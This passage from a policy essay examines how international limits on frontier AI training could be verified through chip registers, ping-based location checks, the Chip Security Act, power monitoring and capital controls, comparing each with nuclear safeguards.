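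| Site visits | IAEA inspections | US officials and Nvidia make some; no international inspectors |
| Records of what chips computed | Material balance | Cloud billing records exist; tamper-resistant meters are only designs |

### Registering chips and declaring sites

A chip becomes harder to trace after its first sale. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes an analyst who says BIS, the US export-control office, has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the initial export.

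CNAS (2025), a national-security think tank in Washington, proposed that BIS require a notice whenever anyone exports or re-exports a controlled AI chip or passes it to a new owner. Together, the notices would form a register, and CNAS thinks BIS could demand them under its existing powers. So far BIS gets only the narrower reports that American companies file under the November exemption for their own data centres.

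Inspectors would also need owners to declare where their chips run and which large training runs they plan. Governments have tried parts of this. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, told cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about as much as 100,000 H100s. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Britain tests models by agreement with their developers. Ansari points out that all three approaches rely on developers' own compute figures, and none of these governments has set up an independent technical way to check them.

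### How a signal shows where a chip is

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that GPS signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Most proposals locate a chip by timing a signal instead. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a short message, or ping. The chip replies with a message signed with a secret key, which proves its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

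Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid reply from a chip 5 milliseconds after sending it a request. The signal can have travelled at most 1,500 kilometres out and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server, closer than any part of China. The chip is probably much closer still, because signals travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light and lose time in switches. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

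The method can only set a maximum distance. A slow reply might come from a distant chip or from a busy network, so it gives officials a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the chip is far away. Small delays also limit precision, because if network equipment holds up a reply by a fifth of a millisecond, the maximum distance grows by nearly 20 miles.

Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that the basic technique for tracking chips has worked in demonstrations on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips and combines server data with signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States to use the free tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia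 To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to customers that refuse. The article also cites a report that Nvidia supports the tool's signed replies only on its recent Blackwell and Vera Rubin chip families. If so, the tool would be of little use for tracing H100s and H200s, the chips in the Hao Global smuggling case.

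A location check is also only as trustworthy as the key that identifies the chip. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* describes a prototype that recognises each chip by its physical traits rather than by a key. It identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

### CSET's case for pings and inspectors

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares pings with the alternatives on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Roughly, these mean that an outsider can confirm the answer, the answer is close to the truth, cheating is hard, and officials can repeat the check. The methods included checks in person, by video and by mail, inventory software, and three ways of locating a chip electronically. Only pings and in-person checks met all four criteria,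 and all the others fell short on security.

The researchers compared the costs of these two methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating how many diverted chips each method would find. Pings found at least as many chips per dollar as visits in every scenario. Cost seems a fairly weak objection to location verification. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a system based on signal delays would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At the prices in the Megaspeed customs records, $1 million would buy about 30 chips. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would equal the price of about 3,000 chips. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

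CSET wants a single body to know where each chip should be and to check that it is there, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, but CSET recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Inspectors would visit sites with suspicious results. At first, each company could use any method that meets the four criteria, so that BIS could see what works before making one compulsory.

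In the study, CSET expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News, CSET says pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to confirm that a chip is in the building its owner declared. Pings also can't show who is using a chip, which matters when customers rent chips from abroad. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

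A ping shows less than an intact IAEA seal does, because at best it places a chip within a circle 40 miles across.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make checks on exported chips compulsory (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Commerce would choose the mechanism from options that include inspections, company attestations and pings. Companies would have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when the mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries. The bill would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported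 chip's location and user.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for. The IAEA, by contrast, can make some visits at two hours' notice. Rehman also finds the deadlines too long. The bill's 2025 version allowed 180 days for the basic mechanism, and under the 2026 version any stronger mechanism might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes.

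In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for including them (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the text and the Act was not law. Faisal describes the Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so Commerce may still have a choice of method.

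The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The requirements are not entirely new, because an earlier BIS authorisation, described in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, required applicants to show that their chips had not left the approved country and named signal delay as one possible way to do so.

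Nvidia has also said it wants "no backdoors", "no kill switches" and "no spyware" in its chips. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text says it does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a third objection, that the plan ignores how companies build, deploy and move chips. That objection has some force because the system would miss chips during shipping and storage, but it could still find them once someone plugs them in.

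Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do what the bill requires. He says they responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

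Foster has an interest in the bill, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which makes his account more believable, at least for newer chips. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect, which is much closer to the kill switch Nvidia objects to.

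### Why a chip count settles less than a uranium count

Counting chips reveals less than counting uranium does. When inspectors confirm that a declared stock of uranium is still in its sealed container, they know it isn't in a bomb, and the main remaining question is whether the country has another stock that it hasn't declared. But a chip in its declared rack may be doing what an agreement forbids. Its owner can use it for weather forecasting in the morning and for training an AI model in the afternoon, and an inspector who counts it the next day will see no difference.

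A chip count shows which training runs are too large to finish in a practical time. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 43,000 H100s three months, or about 10,700 chip-years. A company with 5,000 H100s would need more than two years, so inspectors could reasonably spend their time elsewhere. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish the run using about 11 per cent of its annual capacity.

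To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for about 90 per cent of what the chips did. In a data centre ten times larger, that share would rise to about 99 per cent. If 5 per cent of the larger site's work went unexplained, it could include nearly five such runs. Inspectors face the same problem with plutonium at large reprocessing plants.

Before allocating chips to neoclouds, Nvidia now wants to know who will rent the chips and how much capacity each customer needs (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). These lists help a supplier follow the November rule, but they don't show what the customers compute.

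### Recording what chips compute

Ansari rates 20 hardware-based ways to monitor, verify or restrict computing, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud companies' billing records are the most ready. They already show how many chips a customer used, for how long and how the chips were linked. But each company sees only its own customers, and the records don't cover developers that own their chips.

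Software can also guess what kind of work a cluster is doing from its power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, 20 of them AI training, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of the training jobs and 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 19 of the 20 training jobs, along with about 500 others. Inspectors looking for frontier training could dismiss most of these false alarms because the jobs would be too small. A bigger problem is that the classifiers achieved 95 per cent accuracy under cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a customer who wants to mislead it.

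A meter on the chip would give inspectors a more direct record, and Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest uses the H100's existing counters for operations, memory access and power. Engineers built these for debugging, so Ansari considers them the weakest against a hostile owner. The second design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about 0.5 per cent of an H100. The third uses a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything entering or leaving the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would reduce speed.

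Ansari puts on-chip metering in the "requires R&D" category and cites another study that found no working prototypes. Ansari argues that meters should meet the standard the IAEA uses for its own equipment, which is that tampering should leave evidence but need not be impossible. Inspectors would still have to visit the data centre to look for that evidence.

Even a perfect count of operations would not show whether they trained a new model or ran an existing one. Cryptographic proof of training is meant to address this by letting a developer prove that a training run followed the rules without revealing the methods used. Ansari ranks it among the least mature mechanisms, although a treaty would need it most.

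### Checking limits on research

Some advocates of a halt want to restrict research as well as training, because better algorithms would make a cap on training less effective. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with research restrictions. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has co-written a draft agreement for such a halt.

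Chip controls would help much less here. Scher cites a study that found about half of the innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than 8 H100s provide, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s could do that much work in about five days, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But researchers would still need bigger and more visible tests, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models.

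Many of Scher's 28 proposed measures therefore involve watching people and organisations. Governments could protect and pay whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does, with more than $2 billion paid since 2010. Full-time auditors could work inside AI companies, as federal inspectors do at American nuclear power stations. AI tools could read a company's code and report only whether it broke the rules.

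Scher thinks tens of thousands of people are capable of frontier research, few enough that monitoring them might be feasible. Monitoring will get harder as AI systems take over the work, because they are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers. But closely monitoring software would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

Some of the proposals, such as lie detectors and sting operations, would be unpleasant to live under, and Scher accepts that some may prove undesirable. Governments may also hesitate to use the powers they negotiate. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

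### Why access reassures and exposes

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the most developed case for optimism. It reviews the checks behind nonproliferation treaties, US–Soviet arms limits and nuclear test bans. In each of these three areas, the strongest widely used system had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. Before governments improved them, weaker systems had missed major violations.

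That record is encouraging but limited. It includes few attempted violations, and nobody can count those that remain secret. The strongest nonproliferation system combines comprehensive safeguards with the Additional Protocol, which Iran stopped applying in 2021. Baker's finding therefore applies only while a government lets inspectors in.

Baker considers rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips, with verification devices built into the chips. He argues that preparation could make the main obstacles of secrecy, cost and lack of precedent no worse than ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. Nearly all states told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed the locations of nuclear weapon bases. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections,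 or less. As for precedent, nuclear inspections began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities.

The argument holds only if engineers develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data, and governments build a limited system that they can expand quickly once they have the political will. In late 2026 neither condition is met. Ansari's ratings suggest that the necessary hardware is still years away, and the location checks in use today serve American export law, not an agreement between rivals. The optional register in the Chip Security Act could become a small start on the second condition.

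In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) doubts that better technology will be enough. He draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that shows a state is complying can also reveal weaknesses its rival could exploit. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance. A joint secretariat would compare tamper-evident records with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. The secretariat could use the records to confirm that a run stayed within the rules, but a rival might also learn from them when a laboratory was preparing a new model and how much computing power it could spare.

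Nuclear inspectors can weigh reactor fuel without learning how to build a bomb, but an inspector who reads training code to find out what it does will see the methods the company most wants to protect. Baker hopes privacy-preserving checks would reduce that exposure, but Daley replies that each limit on what inspectors see leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI analysis could make the problem worse, because it would find more violations in the records and extract more secrets from them.

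Daley's example is the 1963 negotiation over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspecting each other's territory. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

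An international network of 300 sensor stations can now pick up signals from nuclear tests, so monitors depend much less on access to the country they are watching. Training runs send out no such signals, so outsiders need records from inside a data centre to learn what its chips computed.

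## Power and capital: supporting layers or separate chokepoints

Outsiders can, however, observe some of the electricity and money that go into a large training run. How much governments could achieve by restricting either depends on how power and capital relate to chips.

Most nuclear controls are successive barriers to obtaining fissile material. A secret weapons programme has to pay a supplier without alarming a bank, get equipment past a licensing office and then hide the finished plant from inspectors. A group that stole enough fissile material would bypass all of these controls. Chips, power and capital, by contrast, are complements. An AI developer needs all three, and whichever is in shortest supply limits how far it can scale.

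### Which input sets the limit

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s but has only 78 megawatts to run them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so the developer can run 60,000. An export rule that denied it 30,000 of the chips would have made no difference, because it could still have run 60,000 of the remaining 70,000. No regulator planned the power shortage, but it restrains the developer more than the rule would. If the developer then bought enough generators to run more than 70,000 chips, the rule would hold it to 70,000. An evaluator would call the rule useless before that purchase but might call it a success afterward.

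An AI developer needs chips, power and capital, so a government could in principle stop a project by cutting off any one of them, but in practice it has to pick one that is a chokepoint.

Developers can also trade one input for another. Money buys both chips and power, and plentiful power can make up for weak chips. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system outperforms Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 by using many more chips. Huawei's system draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's, and does less than half as much work per unit of energy. Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia shows the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s and 170 megawatts for its computers. That is about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, while a real H100 needs about 1.3.

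China can do this because it has so much electricity. *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026), an essay on power and chips, cites figures of about 3,400 gigawatts of generating capacity in China, including 370 added in 2024. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 351 megawatts for its computers by early 2028, about a thousandth of what China added that year. The essay also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the United States will be 47 gigawatts short by 2028. An international cap on electricity for AI would therefore hurt American developers first, while a cap on chips hurts Chinese ones.

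The scarcest input can also change within a few years. Epoch AI expects Huawei's main constraint to begin shifting from memory supply to the performance of each chip by 2028.

### The shortage of power equipment

The largest AI sites now need about as much power as a large power station produces. Epoch AI estimated that Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, which would imply that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Its computers would draw roughly 0.8 to 1.5 gigawatts, excluding cooling, depending on how many of the chips are newer, more efficient models.

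A developer that buys this much power from a utility needs a new grid connection and large transformers, and may wait years for them. Many developers would rather generate their own power with gas turbines, but those are scarce too. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 delivery (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy's backlog was nearly 70 gigawatts in August, with waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

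The market for large turbines resembles a chokepoint in that three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power, dominate it, but the shortage is already attracting new supply. All three are expanding production, and the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market, as Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*. Siemens Energy also plans to make 50 per cent more transformers by 2030. No company has entered ASML's market for extreme ultraviolet machines in the same way.

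Turbines also have too many buyers outside AI to make a good chokepoint. In *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026), Siemens Energy executives say that orders come from various growing industries as well as from data centres. A licence requirement for turbines would therefore burden ordinary utilities and factories, and an AI developer could still use solar panels, batteries or an existing power station. The shortage may delay American AI projects by years, but a government would struggle to use it to control projects in other countries.

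Turbine makers' order books could still give early warning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests using records from suppliers of data-centre components to find hidden sites. A company that reserves a turbine for 2031 reveals part of its plans years before it installs any chips, although the order alone does not show that the power is for AI.

### Could a government ration electricity by purpose?

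Governments can cut off electricity more easily than they can confiscate chips. In 2018 a public utility in Washington state looked for homes with long spikes in electricity use, found people mining cryptocurrency, and disconnected or fined those who exceeded their connection's capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat a complete shutdown as the last resort that would still work at a monitored data centre if every subtler check failed.

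Rationing by purpose is harder, because an ordinary meter cannot show whether a data centre is training a frontier model or answering customers' questions.

A meter that takes more frequent readings might distinguish training from ordinary use of a finished model. During training, thousands of chips usually calculate together, exchange their results and start again, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm even when its pace drifts. On simulated data, the software detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator had declared as ordinary use but had not otherwise tried to hide, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

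The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked, which was to vary the amount of work greatly from step to step. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the software still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small training experiments, it also took about two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

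These are good results for a cheap device that does not access the developer's code, but they come from simulations. The software needs at least two readings a second, and most smart meters record only every 15 minutes or every hour, so someone would have to install new equipment. The test also compared training only with running AI models, so it does not settle Ansari's objection that power use alone may not distinguish training from work such as climate simulation.

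Even with perfect meters, a government could ration electricity only on its own territory. Countries generate most of their own power, so electricity exporters could not form an equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Within a country, a site with its own turbines would not depend on the utility.

### What satellites and utility records can show

Satellites find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same rooftop units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts and often miss smaller ones. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single analysis, in which image-recognition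 software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none of the four below it. They also think that someone who tried hard might hide a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

A cluster at the US rental limit of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, is far too small for satellites to find. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip, so 760 of them would draw 0.97 megawatts at full rating. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that real jobs use about 80 per cent of the rating and that cooling adds 60 per cent to that. On those figures, the 760 chips would draw about 1.2 megawatts from the grid. The table compares this with other holdings, assuming each has its own building.

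| Chips | Power from the grid | Share of a 1-gigawatt site | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 26 kilowatts | 0.003% | A cooperating utility |
| 760 H100s | 1.2 megawatts | 0.12% | A cooperating utility |
| 10,000 H100s | 16 megawatts | 1.6% | Analysts with satellite images |
| 43,000 H100s (10²⁶ operations in three months) | 70 megawatts | 7% | Analysts with satellite images |

At a gigawatt site, the power drawn by 760 chips would fall within the meter's margin of error. The best billing meters are accurate to about 0.1 per cent, which is 1 megawatt at that scale, and many are accurate only to 0.5 per cent, or 5 megawatts. The November rule also concerns customers who rent part of a data centre, and no electricity meter can show whose programs the chips are running.

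Utilities can find much smaller loads than satellites can if a hidden site has its own meter. Parshall studied clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that a draft treaty by Scher and others would leave unregistered. Such a cluster uses as much electricity as about 20 American households, day and night, while most businesses use far less after closing. Sacramento's utility has flagged customers for police at a seventh of that load. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility compared the power entering each part of the grid with what its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

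A careful evader would put the chips inside a factory or office building that already uses a lot of electricity. In Parshall's main scenario, a developer wants to complete 10²⁶ operations within two years and hides 16-chip clusters at 131 sites, which exchange updates over ordinary internet connections. The United States has about 235,000 buildings where a developer could hide a cluster. If inspectors visit about 5,300 of these at random over the two years, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one cluster, because the developer escapes detection only if they miss all 131 sites. This would require roughly 2,650 visits a year, compared with the 30,000 or so that the US workplace safety agency already makes.

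Smaller projects are harder to detect. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 hidden clusters, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year, or 40,000 if the developer chose much larger buildings. The worst case is a single hidden holding of 760 H100s, because inspectors would have to visit 95 per cent of the possible sites to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

Parshall assumes that a government trusts its own country's grid data, that every visit to the right building succeeds and that nobody generates power off the grid. The method could therefore help a government police companies at home but would work much less well against another government. Scher and Thiergart point out that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could perhaps power a large data centre in secret.

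Power use will also become a weaker sign of AI capability each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an annual improvement of about 1.6 times in chips' performance per watt. If algorithms also improve 1.9 times a year, the rate Patel and Han measured, the power needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds annually. Within two years, a run as capable as the 70-megawatt one in the table would need less than the 10-megawatt satellite limit. Centrifuges made enrichment plants harder to notice in the same way.

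### Spending that a developer has to disclose

Kemp put the cost of a small centrifuge plant at perhaps $20 million, which a government can easily hide in its budget. Frontier AI costs thousands of times as much. On 2 November 2026, while preparing to go public, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in future commitments, with some payments running to 2045 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). Contract conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of that. Eight days later the company raised the total to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

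Anyone could read this filing years before most of the chips exist, so spending gives the earliest warning of a very large project. But the filing exists because securities law protects investors, and a private company or a government laboratory can keep such figures to itself. The totals also do not separate training from serving customers. Spending is less useful for detecting small projects, since 760 H100s cost about $26 million at the prices in the Megaspeed customs records, and few people would notice a company spending that much.

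Capital could also become the scarcest input without government action. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) observes that Anthropic must keep paying for computing while its customers can leave at any time. If demand slowed and investors lost confidence, frontier developers might cut back more than any current export rule would require.

### Rules on investing in Chinese AI

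The United States already restricts where some AI capital can go. Under rules that took effect in January 2025, Americans and the foreign companies they control may not make certain investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI. For AI, the ban depends on what a system is for or how much compute went into training it. Investors must notify the Treasury of some other deals. It received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That figure cannot show how well the programme works, because nobody knows how many deals the rules deterred.

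In October 2026 the Treasury proposed much wider rules that would ban American investment in Chinese developers of any AI system, whatever its purpose or size (WilmerHale, *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules*, 2026). The draft calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. The rules would also cover Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, but exempt stock purchases and deals of $50,000 or less (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has mostly been relaxed about technology controls. The Treasury set 7 December as the deadline for comments.

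Because the ban no longer has a compute threshold, Chinese developers cannot escape it by using better algorithms to train with less compute. But it does little about developers that need no American money. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, whose capital cost Epoch AI puts at $6.4 billion, and it has no publicly traded shares for American funds to buy. The Chinese government can also finance projects that it considers important. The Treasury justifies the ban partly by the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment and help companies succeed, such as advice and contacts. China may find those harder to replace than the money, but losing them is more likely to slow a young company than to stop an established one.

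### The record of nuclear finance controls

Governments have also tried to cut off money for nuclear weapons. Resolution 1540 covers financing as well as exports, and UN sanctions have required states to freeze the assets of named people and companies linked to the North Korean and Iranian programmes. Banks do most of the enforcement by checking customers and payments against lists of names. They have trouble recognising a new front company, or a payment for industrial equipment meant for a weapons programme.

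In 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of helping North Korea launder money. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million, and banks elsewhere became wary of North Korean customers. North Korea still tested its first nuclear device the next year. It has since found ways to get money without a bank's approval, and a UN panel investigated suspected North Korean cyberattacks that took about $3 billion between 2017 and 2023. Financial sanctions probably helped bring Iran to its 2015 nuclear agreement, but Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent after the United States reimposed them.

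Finance controls have raised costs, exposed some buyers and given diplomats something to offer in negotiations, but they have not stopped a government determined to pay for a bomb. Frontier AI costs so much more that losing outside capital could stop a company that depends on it, such as Anthropic. Finance controls would have much less effect on a government, or on a technology company that can pay from its own profits.

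### If chips stopped being the scarcest input

Each input could do three jobs: block a project, warn outsiders about it or help them check what a developer has declared.

| Input | Barrier | Warning sign | Check on declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Strong while few companies make them | Good at the factory, weaker after resale | Shows capacity but not use |
| Power | Weak, except against developers at home | Good above about 10 megawatts; below that, only with the utility's help | Good for the size of large sites, promising for spotting training |
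| Capital | Weak against states and rich companies | Earliest of the three, but only for companies that publish accounts | Shows scale but not use |

The checks are most useful together. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips have no traceable owner. If each drew as much power as an H100, running them all would take about 1.6 gigawatts, which would be hard to hide in one place. Whoever has them must have spread them over many sites or left some switched off.

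Treaty proposals focus heavily on chips. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chip locations, five include power-use monitoring and two include financial intelligence. None of the measures in their comparison would ration electricity or investment. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" for large training runs. It would work entirely through chips, the supplies needed to make them and the people who use them. The researchers chose these measures because each targets a chokepoint in the compute supply chain.

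That choice is sensible while chips are scarce, but it leaves governments little to fall back on. If Huawei or another supplier sold large numbers of good chips to anyone, export licences would restrain few buyers, and a register would miss every chip whose manufacturer did not report it. Developers would run short of power or money before they ran short of chips, and no group of exporting states controls either one. Governments could still watch for large sites and large sums, and refuse electricity to developers at home, but they would have little left to deny a developer abroad.

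Nuclear controls held up better after a similar loss. Export controls on centrifuges became much less effective once Pakistan and Iran could make their own. But both countries still needed fissile material, and inspectors could measure Iran's for as long as its government let them in.

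## Why states accepted nuclear controls, and whether AI powers would

Inspectors can measure a country's uranium only while its government lets them in. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised in the NPT never to acquire them and has agreed to IAEA safeguards. If states agreed because supply controls left them little choice, governments that control chips might hope for a similar result with AI. The precedent is much less encouraging if states agreed mainly because they did not want nuclear weapons, since nearly every government wants AI.

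### Why only nine states have the bomb

In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave President Kennedy a secret study naming eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually acquired them, though South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never did, although all were rich industrial countries.

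In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear weapons at the charity Longview Philanthropy, argues that only nine states have nuclear weapons because most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against them. Alliances reduced the benefits, since a country under American or Soviet protection had less need of its own weapons and risked losing that protection if it built them. Export controls, inspections and the threat of sanctions or attack made acquiring them harder and riskier. Robichaud suspects that a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, which grew out of horror at their use, mattered even more.

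A rough count helps separate these explanations. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) lists 17 countries that took serious steps towards a bomb after 1954. Seven of them got one. The other ten were Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria and Taiwan. Had all ten succeeded and kept their weapons, there would be 19 nuclear-armed states today instead of nine.

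Some of the ten programmes ended for reasons other than supply controls. War ended Iraq's, American pressure did much to end South Korea's and Taiwan's, and Argentina and Brazil settled their rivalry and opened their plants to each other's inspectors. Well over a hundred other states never seriously tried to build a bomb. Controls may have discouraged some of them from starting, an effect that a count of programmes leaves out, but many had no enemy that a bomb would deter.

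Technical difficulty explains some of the delays. Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium between 1981 and 1991, and most of them failed. But Kemp's 14 countries acquired centrifuges with modest resources, so difficulty alone doesn't adequately explain why countries as capable as Japan or Germany have held back for decades.

Sanctions are harder to judge because their successes are less visible than their failures. A government that fears losing trade may drop its nuclear plans before anyone imposes sanctions. The governments that do incur sanctions, such as North Korea's, are often the most willing to bear them. Robichaud finds a mixed record in the hard cases but thinks the threat of sanctions has deterred other states.

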